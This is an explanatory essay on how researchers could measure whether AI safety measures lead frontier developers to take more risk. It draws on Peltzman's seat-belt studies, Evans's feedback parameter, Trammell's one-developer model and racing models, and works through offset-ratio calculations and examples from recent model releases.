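# How to measure whether AI safety measures change developers' risk-taking

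## Risk compensation and the decisions AI developers make

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. For example, a driver fits winter tires and then drives faster on snow because the car grips better. The tires still help, but the extra speed offsets part of their benefit, so the chance of a crash falls by less than a braking test would suggest. Economists often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety rules made the idea famous.

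Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may do something similar. A safety measure here is anything meant to lower the risk of an AI system at a given level of capability and use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a test, a company policy, or a law. If the measure works, a developer might respond by releasing its next model sooner, opening it to more people, or testing it less. Do developers do this, and how could anyone find out?

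### Compensation and homeostasis

Risk compensation is the fairly modest claim that people respond to added protection by taking more risk. This could offset a little of the protection, most of it or, in a bad case, more than all of it. Risk homeostasis, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982, is a much stronger claim. Wilde held that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. If their cars get better brakes, they will, once they notice, drive in a way that brings the risk back to where it was. Under this theory, only a change in the target would permanently reduce accidents.

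Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The road death rate fell markedly for about 18 months, then returned to its old trend. Wilde's interpretation was that drivers took more care while the new arrangement felt dangerous and relaxed once it did not. This fits homeostasis and plain risk compensation equally well, since both predict that people take more care when they feel less safe. The two theories differ in their long-run predictions, and the long-run evidence counts against homeostasis. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard to explain if drivers kept returning to a fixed level of risk. A defender can reply that the target level changed, but then the theory no longer rules out very much.

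Hedlund's 2000 review of the research found risk compensation in some settings and not in others, according to the summary in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Hedlund named four factors that make a difference: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it does, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have over the situation. All four seem to apply strongly to AI developers, who build many of their safeguards themselves and test how well they work, have rivals to beat, and choose their own release dates. Compensation by developers is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Nearly all the research concerns people who risk their own health, whereas a developer is an organization, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers.

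### What a causal estimate needs

People often infer risk compensation from a simple before-and-after comparison. The equipment got safer, the accidents went up, so the users must have grown careless. An invented climbing club shows what is wrong with this:

- 2024, old ropes: 1,000 climbs, 10 injuries.
- 2025, stronger ropes: 1,000 climbs, 15 injuries.

The same two lines of figures could arise in two ways. The members may have trusted the new ropes and taken chances. Or the club may have decided over the winter to move to a steeper cliff, and bought the ropes for that reason. If it would have had 25 injuries there with the old ropes, the new ropes prevented ten, and the members may have climbed as carefully as before.

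The missing number is how many injuries the club would have had in 2025 with its old ropes. This is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the safety measure. Nobody can observe it because the club bought new ropes. The decision to move to a steeper cliff is a confounder. It affects both the safety measure and the risk taken, so it can create a link between them or hide one. AI has the same kind of confounder, since developers add stronger safeguards when they think a model is more dangerous.

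To get around this problem, a researcher needs an identification strategy, which is a comparison together with the assumptions under which it separates the effect of the measure from everything else that changed. Say a second club moved to the same cliff in the same spring, but a strike at the factory delayed its ropes by a year. Its injuries that year can be used to estimate how many the first club would have suffered without ropes, as long as the members of the two clubs were about equally skilled and bold. If the second club instead had no ropes because its members cared little about safety and never ordered them, that assumption would be doubtful and its injury count would be a poor guide.

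An experimenter who controls the safety measure can avoid most of these worries. The study of language models does this in a small way. Its test for risk compensation describes a decision with a risky option and asks the model how likely it would be to go ahead. A second version adds only a statement that a new regulation has reduced the risk, so the researchers can attribute a change in the answer to that statement. They can't run the same test on an AI company's real product launches, because they can't present the same launch to the same company twice.

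Even if a researcher knew exactly how many injuries would have happened without the ropes, the comparison would show only the ropes' net effect, which combines the protection they provide with any change in how people climb. To measure risk compensation, the researcher has to separate these two effects, for instance by recording which routes the members choose as well as how often they get hurt.

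### From a trained model to a release

A study of risk compensation in AI would record the series of decisions a developer makes, from training a model to putting it on sale. The release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes most of these steps.

The first step, testing for dangerous capabilities, starts before training has finished. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can appear less capable than it is. Some tests run automatically. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

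Other tests need people, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously before release. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defense to work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its help 0. Developers have discretion in how they interpret evidence like this and in how much of it they gather. Anthropic writes that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip the most laborious work, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

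The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one, and acknowledged some uncertainty about both judgments. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could worsen existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release.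 A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level because it can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step.

Crossing a threshold changes the safeguards a release requires, but does not by itself stop the release. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also released the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which blocks less. Testers then attack the safeguards.

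Developers also choose how strict to make the safeguards. Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had restricted more in Fable 5, but kept a wide safety margin elsewhere because the new model was better at hacking. The looser rule could have been a response to better safeguards, customer complaints, or a new view of the danger. Only the first would be risk compensation, and the rule alone is not enough to tell which reason applied.

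At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide how much risk to take are largely the people who run the business. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

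Risk also begins before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats use inside the company as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own testing and monitoring. A study that looked only at release dates would miss any risks a developer takes during that stage.

### What outsiders see

The public's main source of information is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It is largely Anthropic's own account, because the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though outside groups such as the evaluator METR also tested the model. Anthropic also publishes a redacted risk report on all its models every three to six months. At least 200 employees can read the full text. An outside review is required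 only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

In the United States, at least, the government sees more than the public does. In May 2026 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreements that let officials examine models before they reach the market. But in August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, a voluntary process. In September six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms, which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as deliberately light. Gan (2026),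 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the signatories do not have to publish their audit results.

The biggest gap for a study of risk compensation is evidence of what developers would have done without a given safeguard. A system card describes the model as it was on its release date and the tests the company ran. If any record exists of the release date managers had in mind before a new safeguard was ready, or of the tests they would have ordered without it, it would be in internal plans and messages.

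### Why it matters, and what evidence there is

The value of a safety measure is the harm it prevents after everyone has adjusted to it. Suppose a new filter would cut the chance of a serious misuse by 40 percent if the developer changed nothing else. If the developer responds to the filter by releasing a stronger model, and this offsets half the gain, the cut is 20 percent. Anyone choosing between paying for the filter and pressing for a rule that limits what developers may release needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. A regulator who assumes risk compensation without measuring it may also reject a measure that works. Opponents of safety equipment on trains were already using the risk compensation argument in the nineteenth century.

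The case that risk compensation occurs in AI development has so far rested mainly on argument and theoretical models. The argument is that companies find it easier to release a model that behaves reliably, so techniques that make models more reliable may lead them to release more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, ones. The best reply is that a company can compensate only if it is holding back to begin with. If it is already moving as fast as it can, it has no caution left to relax, so added risk-taking won't offset the benefit of safety work.

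Some evidence now suggests that safety worries sometimes hold developers back. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it checked its safeguards. A company that slows down when its safeguards lag might well speed up when they improve. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the announcement came within weeks of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which could have forced a pause regardless of the state of the safeguards.

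No published study appears to have estimated risk compensation from the behavior of frontier developers. The closest figure comes from a model by Gan, in which competing companies offset 26–34% of a safety gain by racing faster. Gan states that the model's inputs are illustrative, not causal estimates.

The closest thing to direct observation of behaviour is the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The participants were volunteers who had no company to run or model to release. They raced each other to develop an imaginary AI, choosing between safe development and an unsafe option that was faster and had a higher payoff but carried a private risk. They often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk tested, including the highest, and chose it more when they were behind. Competition can therefore increase risk-taking even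 when no new safety measure has been introduced, and a study of real developers would have to separate this effect from risk compensation.

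## Defining what would count as compensation by an AI developer

A study of risk compensation needs a quantity to estimate. The offset ratio is the share of the expected risk reduction that disappears because conduct changed:

offset ratio = (actual risk after − risk after with conduct unchanged) / (risk before − risk after with conduct unchanged)

Suppose the chance of a serious misuse is 10 percent a year. A new filter would lower it to 6 percent if the developer changed nothing else, but the developer also releases a stronger model, and the chance ends up at 8 percent. The ratio of the lost reduction to the expected reduction is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means the filter lowered the risk as much as expected, 1 means the risk did not change, and anything above 1 means the public would have been safer without the filter. The ratio is negative if the developer becomes more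 careful.

"Before" and "after" are slightly misleading words. A developer's business usually grows with or without a new filter, and the risk grows with it, so a study that takes "before" to mean last year will count ordinary growth as compensation. All three terms should refer to the same date. The two counterfactuals are then the risk today if there were no filter, and the risk today if the filter had been added but the developer had behaved as though it hadn't.

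The choice of unit can change how much compensation a study finds. Suppose the filter halves the number of harmful answers per million conversations, and the developer, reassured, opens the model to twice as many people. The offset ratio is 0 if harm is measured per conversation, but 1 if it is measured in total. Total harm is the better unit because it is the harm the public experiences. A developer may also take months to respond to a safer product, so a study that ends early will find less compensation than a longer one.

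The denominator of the offset ratio is the hardest part to estimate for AI. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Overestimating that reduction can look exactly like compensation. If everyone expected the filter to cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, but it could only cut it to 8, a researcher would calculate an offset ratio of 0.6 for a developer that had not changed its behavior.

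### Evans's feedback parameter

Traffic researchers faced the same problem of definition decades ago. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of a book on road safety, Leonard Evans compared the safety change that engineers expect if road users behave as before with the change that actually happens:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

Evans called f the human behavior feedback parameter. The offset ratio is −f. If engineers expect a safety measure to cut deaths by 10 percent and it cuts them by 4 percent, then 1 + f is 0.4, so f is −0.6 and the offset ratio is 0.6.

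Evans describes one experiment that nearly measures f. Subjects in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the subjects' car to accelerate normally or sluggishly. Normal acceleration gave the drivers an extra half second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. They therefore offset about three quarters of the gain, measured in seconds of margin rather than in crashes. For most measures, Evans thought the evidence was too uncertain to give a specific number and sorted them into ranges instead. Side-guard beams inside car doors belong near f = 0, because hardly any drivers know they are there. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding, which puts f between 0 and −1.

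The value for painted pedestrian crossings was below −1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the drivers' behavior justified.

Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the behavior it names. That objection is fair, since the offset ratio measures how much of a benefit is lost when people change their behavior, and they can change it for more than one reason.

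### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell built a very simple model to explore how large the ratio could be for an AI developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), which falls with C and rises with S.

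If all goes well, the company's payoff is C + k. Trammell measures capability by its value to the company, so one more unit of C is worth one more unit of payoff. The constant k is the value the company puts on a world without the AI, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The company therefore maximizes

(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

The slope of this expression with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. It is zero when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. If S is less than k, the company does best to set C to zero and deploy nothing dangerous.

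When k = 1 and S = 2, the company picks C = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−1/2), or 39.3 percent. If safety work doubles to S = 4 and the company stays at C = 1, the risk drops to 22.1 percent. But the company's best choice is now C = 3, which raises the risk to 52.8 percent, so the added safety work has made a catastrophe more likely. The offset ratio is (52.8 − 22.1) / (39.3 − 22.1), or 1.78 when calculated from the unrounded risks.

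This happens because the company adds capability until the proportional gain in its payoff equals the proportional loss in its chance of survival. Per unit of capability, the gain is 1/(C + k) and the loss is 1/S. Doubling S halves the loss, so the company adds capability until C + k has also doubled. Since k is fixed, C has to more than double (in this case it triples), which raises C/S and therefore the risk. If k were 0, C would exactly double, the risk would be 63.2 percent regardless of the amount of safety work, and the offset ratio would be 1.

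All of this assumes that the company can always gain by raising C. In practice, beyond some point, a stronger or more widely available model would bring in no more than it costs, even if it were perfectly safe. The table compares the results with no ceiling on C and with a ceiling of 1.5, again for k = 1.

| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Risk | C with a ceiling of 1.5 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
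| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% | 1 | 39.3% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 45.1% | 1.5 | 45.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 52.8% | 1.5 | 31.3% |
| 8 | 7 | 58.3% | 1.5 | 17.1% |

With the ceiling, raising S from 2 to 4 reduces the risk from 39.3 to 31.3 percent, and the offset ratio is 0.53. Once the company reaches the ceiling, further safety work lowers the risk with no offset. Aviation seems to have followed a similar path. Hardly anyone would fly if airplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, so early improvements in safety led to more flying and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and there was little to gain from flying recklessly.

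The offset ratio cannot be calculated for the first row of the table. At S = 1 the company deploys nothing and the risk is zero, so the safety work has no risk to reduce and the ratio's denominator is zero. Yet going to S = 2 raises the risk to 39.3 percent. A study of a safeguard that makes a release possible therefore has to report the change in risk directly.

A more dangerous developer can also have a lower offset ratio. Suppose the company believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. Its choice becomes C = 2S − k, and moving from S = 2 to S = 4 raises the true risk from 77.7 to 82.6 percent. This company is much more reckless, but its offset ratio is about 1.2, well below 1.78.

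### Do developers hold back enough to compensate?

One objection is that developers have little caution left to relax, which in this model puts them already at the ceiling. An early reply to Trammell argued that developers were not showing "meaningful restraint". Trammell largely agreed about the situation at the time, but expected restraint to grow as AI systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

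Developers have since made some moves in that direction. Besides OpenAI's training pause, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. These statements are weak evidence that any company has slowed down. The decision on Mythos Preview is better evidence, but it restricted access to the model, and a company can restrict access to one model while training the next at full speed. A study would therefore need to assess restraint separately for each decision, because a developer may have plenty of room to compensate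 by releasing models earlier but almost none to compensate by speeding up research.

Cheaper computing power raises the ceiling, and safety research may too, if it leads to techniques that make models more capable. A developer that was already taking as much risk as it could might then still respond to safety work by taking more, though the increase would probably be smaller than for a developer that had been more cautious.

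The same reply also argued that much safety work, not only model testing, helps people agree on how large the risks are. That could restrain the one developer that thinks the risks are small and would otherwise press ahead. Trammell's S leaves out this effect because it only makes the technology safer. A test that reveals a danger could make a developer more careful, in which case its offset ratio would be negative.

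### A reasonable choice can still endanger others

The company in Trammell's model need not be careless or mistaken to take more risk after safety work doubles. Its expected payoff would be 1.56 if it stayed at C = 1, but is 1.89 if it moves to C = 3. The extra capability is worth the extra risk to the company, much as a driver with better tires may reasonably drive faster to get home sooner.

The company's response can leave other people worse off. A person might value the world without AI as much as the company does but receive only a tenth as much benefit from added capability. The same formula, with 0.1 × C in place of C, gives this person an expected payoff of 0.67 before the safety work. The payoff would have risen to 0.86 if the company had not responded, but it ends up at 0.61. Anyone who receives less than about a sixth of the company's benefit is worse off than if the safety work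 had never happened. The example assumes that the company gives the catastrophe as much weight as everyone else does. If it ignored part of the harm to others, the gap between its payoff and theirs would be wider.

A developer could argue that its models also prevent harm, for instance by finding security flaws before criminals do. This is a good reason to count prevented harm in every term of the offset ratio. It also means that researchers have to specify whose risk, and which risks, they are measuring before anyone can interpret the result.

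### Four responses to keep apart

A researcher who finds a positive offset ratio knows that changes in the developer's conduct cancelled out some of the safety measure's benefit, but not which changes. The simplest possibility, as in Trammell's model, is that the developer releases a more capable AI system or lets more people use it. Limiting capability or access would address this directly.

It would do nothing about crowding out, which is when a developer does less safety work because somebody else is doing more. Suppose a government institute starts testing models for biological risks, and a developer drops its own trials as a result. The developer's model is no more capable and has no more users than it would have had otherwise, but total testing rises by less than the institute's contribution. The obvious remedy is to require the developer to do a minimum amount of testing. Trammell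 deliberately excludes crowding out by assuming that the company does no safety work.

Risk can also move to areas that the safety measure does not cover. Evans cites a study of new traffic signals that found a change in the types of crashes but not in their total number. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the model has classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation" (using a model's answers to train a copy). If confidence in those classifiers led a developer to release a model that was also better at writing fraudulent messages, a study that counted only cyberattacks would miss any resulting rise in fraud. A similar pattern appears when criminals switch from hacking to fraud because a classifier blocks them. Total harm then falls by less than expected, even though the developer has not changed its behavior.

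Planned conditional release is the response most likely to be mistaken for compensation. A developer announces that it will release a more capable model once certain safeguards are in place, builds the safeguards, and then releases the model. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the general idea. If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and it delays the model if they are not ready. In one example, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so the developer may deploy it only where determined people would reliably fail to get that help from it.

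Anthropic handled its Mythos models this way. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in April 2026, the company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said it eventually hoped to offer models of that class at scale, but first needed better safeguards. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it judged "robust enough for a general release", as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The safeguards did cause a more capable model to reach the public, but Anthropic had said in advance that they would, so the release alone is not a sign that it had relaxed its standards.

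In such a case, the developer would be compensating if it departed from the rule, for example by releasing before the condition was met or by lowering the condition because the first results looked good. A study can detect this only if the condition is precise enough to check, and the passage Willison quoted doesn't specify a test that the safeguards had to pass. Keeping to a rule also does not guarantee lower risk. The company in Trammell's model could announce that it will move to C = 3 as soon as S reaches 4 and then do so, and the risk would still rise from 39.3 to 52.8 percent. A study should therefore report separately whether the developer kept to its rule and how the risk changed.

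### What changes when several companies compete

A company with rivals has another reason to turn a safety gain into speed or performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies choose how much safety to give up for a more capable system. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, but also makes it worthwhile to build systems that would previously have been too dangerous. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, writes in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can erase the entire benefit of a breakthrough. As in Trammell's model, the exception is companies already at their performance ceiling.

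Modeling Cooperation considers an offset ratio above 1, meaning a net rise in risk, highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on a particular formula for who wins the race and on a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's model has only one company, so it does not need the first assumption, but it does make the second, because doubling S halves C/S no matter how large C is. Many real safeguards are unlikely to work like that. A filter that stops today's model from giving dangerous help may fail on a much stronger model, in which case the filter gives the developer little reason to release that model. The figure of 1.78 is best read as showing that the ratio can exceed 1, not as a forecast.

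Regulation can cause crowding out between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that makes a system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety, which earns revenue they share, and each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of final safety earns 4, split equally, and a contribution of x costs x². Without regulation, each company contributes 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. If a law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6, the specialist must reach it even if the developer contributes nothing. The developer then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 by contributing nothing, compared with 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 by still contributing 1 unit. So it stops contributing, and the product's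 safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit, though a much smaller one. Laufer and colleagues find this effect in a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety without the law and the specialist was making a profit. A strict enough minimum avoids the problem, and minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. All this depends on whether the developer can rely on the specialist to make up the difference, which is more plausible for a medical chatbot than for a danger that only the original developer can fix.

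Cheaper computing power can lower safety even when nobody has introduced a safety measure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety. A company is more likely to win if it performs better relative to its rivals, but a disaster harms everyone. A 1 percent increase in the computing power used for safety raises safety by α percent, and the same increase for performance raises performance by β percent. Each 1 percent of extra performance lowers safety by θ percent, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. When the companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

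Suppose each company doubles its computing power for both purposes. Its safety level, defined as the odds that it does not cause a disaster, changes by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is 0.84, so the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent. With θ at 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. Jensen and colleagues solved for the companies' best choices numerically, and their result applies to a price cut for every company. A large enough subsidy to only one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety, but a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

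The number of companies also affects the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, is enormously valuable, and that resources spent on speed cannot also go to safety. In this model, dividing the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hit a company just as hard if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Giving every company more resources can lower the risk when there are fewer companies than the critical number, and raise it when there are more.

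In Gan's model, requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a shared limit on capability research spending does. When racing companies put 5 percent of their computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring all of them to put in 25 percent lowers it to 53.6 percent, while the shared limit lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent starting figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison between the policies is more informative than any of the individual numbers.

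Not every model of competition suggests that developers will compensate for better safety. In the one by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading company is above the threshold. Faster progress in safety makes it easier for the companies to keep to a pattern of waiting for the threshold to catch up and then advancing with it. The risk continues while they wait, then stays at zero as they advance with the threshold. In that second phase, better safety leads to more capable AI models at no added risk, so a link between safeguards and capability is not enough to show that compensation has done harm. But racing can remain an equilibrium too, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Restraint is also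 harder to sustain when each company can hide its latest internal AI models for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival can respond.

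## Seat belt laws: comparing places and counting unprotected victims

Models of compensation can produce almost any offset ratio, depending on their assumptions, so the ratio has to be estimated from data. Economists have collected the most data on road deaths and have argued for half a century about what those deaths show.

### Peltzman's predicted death rate

In the mid to late 1960s, the US federal government began to require safety features in new cars, according to Econlib, an economics website. Each car had to have a padded dashboard, a belt for every seat, two braking circuits, a windshield that was harder to break through, and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that supporters of the seat belt standards predicted car occupants' death rate would fall by 10 to 25 percent by 1972. Engineering studies implied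 that road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the required devices.

Peltzman's 1975 study tested this. The federal rules covered the whole country, so he could not compare regulated places with unregulated ones. Instead, he fitted an equation that linked the death rate before regulation to economic and other variables, used it to predict what the later death rate would have been without the rules, and compared that prediction with the actual rate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a 2016 interview with Chris Strong, he recalled that his research assistant could not find any benefit.

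Peltzman concluded that the offsets to the engineers' 20 percent were "virtually complete", according to the abstract reproduced in LibreTexts' online textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation*. He had two offsets in mind. The first was that some buyers would have wanted safer cars without any law, so the rules added less protection than the engineers assumed. The second was that drivers responded by taking more risks. Only the second is risk compensation, so even if Peltzman's figures were right, the offset ratio could have been below 1. His evidence for a change in driving was that occupant deaths had fallen somewhat, while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had risen.

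A complete offset can follow from quite ordinary preferences, as it did in Trammell's model when the company put no value on a world without the AI. LibreTexts describes a similar case in which a driver whose car becomes twice as safe chooses to drive twice as intensively, so the chance of an accident stays the same. With other preferences the offset is only partial, so we cannot tell from theory what real drivers do.

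### Why the prediction was fragile

Peltzman concluded "most confidently" that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He was more guarded about the reason. The abstract of his short book on the same subject, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

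Both results depend on the prediction. If the equation left out anything else that affects road deaths and that changed after the mid-1960s, the study would have counted its effect as an effect of regulation. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which pairs H. C. Joksch's objections with a reply, raised this problem and a more technical one. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Some of the explanatory variables were correlated. When two variables rise together for years, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them matters, and a forecast can go badly wrong once they stop moving together. Peltzman's comparisons between states also disagreed with the national trends about important factors. He acknowledges in his abstract that the rise in pedestrian deaths appeared in the trends over time but not in the comparison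 of states.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman grouped the deaths. If motorcycling becomes more popular, more people will die outside cars even if car drivers behave as before. After Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed some variables he considered misleading, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

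Later estimates disagreed about the size of the offset, but none of these three supported a complete offset. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered its results, and estimated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behavior, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Since one country's history supports such different answers, the weak point is probably the study design. In the 2016 interview, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate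 who handed it in to redo it, although he stood by the theory.

### Deaths that a belt cannot prevent

The idea from Peltzman's study that later researchers kept was to look at pedestrians. Occupant deaths reflect both the protection a belt gives in a crash and any change in driving. A belt does nothing for a pedestrian whom the car hits. If belts change the number of pedestrian deaths, they must do so by changing how people drive. Pedestrian deaths are therefore an unprotected outcome, meaning harm to people, or in areas, that the safety measure does not protect. (Spectators and pit crews play the same part in studies of motor racing.)

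The test misses any extra risk to a car's occupants. A belted driver who speeds up on an empty highway at night mostly endangers the people in the car, so counting pedestrian victims will not detect the added risk.

Even if worse driving endangers everyone equally, pedestrian deaths are only a small part of the damage. Suppose 1,000 occupants and 150 pedestrians die each year in a state. A belt law would save 100 occupants if people drove as before, but drivers become slightly less careful, and deaths of both kinds end up 5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The 45 extra occupant deaths and 7 or 8 extra pedestrian deaths cancel more than half of the expected saving of 100 lives, an offset ratio of about 0.53. Occupant deaths still fall overall, so the only visible increase is the 7 or 8 pedestrian deaths, and a count of around 150 can easily vary by a dozen from year to year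 by chance.

A researcher can address this gap by comparing the actual fall in occupant deaths with the fall engineers would expect. Evans did this for belt laws in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* and found that the two agreed closely. He estimated his feedback parameter at between −0.1 and 0.2, which corresponds to an offset ratio between −0.2 and 0.1. However, the expected fall is hard to calculate because it depends on how well belts work in a crash, how many people start wearing them, and whether people who buckle up only because of the law are riskier drivers than those who already did.

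### Comparing states with one another

Unlike Peltzman, Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, could study a safety measure that took effect in different places at different times. New York's belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav collected figures on deaths and belt use for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

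Their basic tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got the measure with the change in a group that did not. Suppose occupant deaths per billion miles fall from 22 to 18 in a state that passes a law, and from 20 to 18 in a state that does not. The method attributes the first state's extra drop of 2 deaths per billion miles to the law. This assumes that, without the law, the death rates in both states would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The states can start with different death rates.

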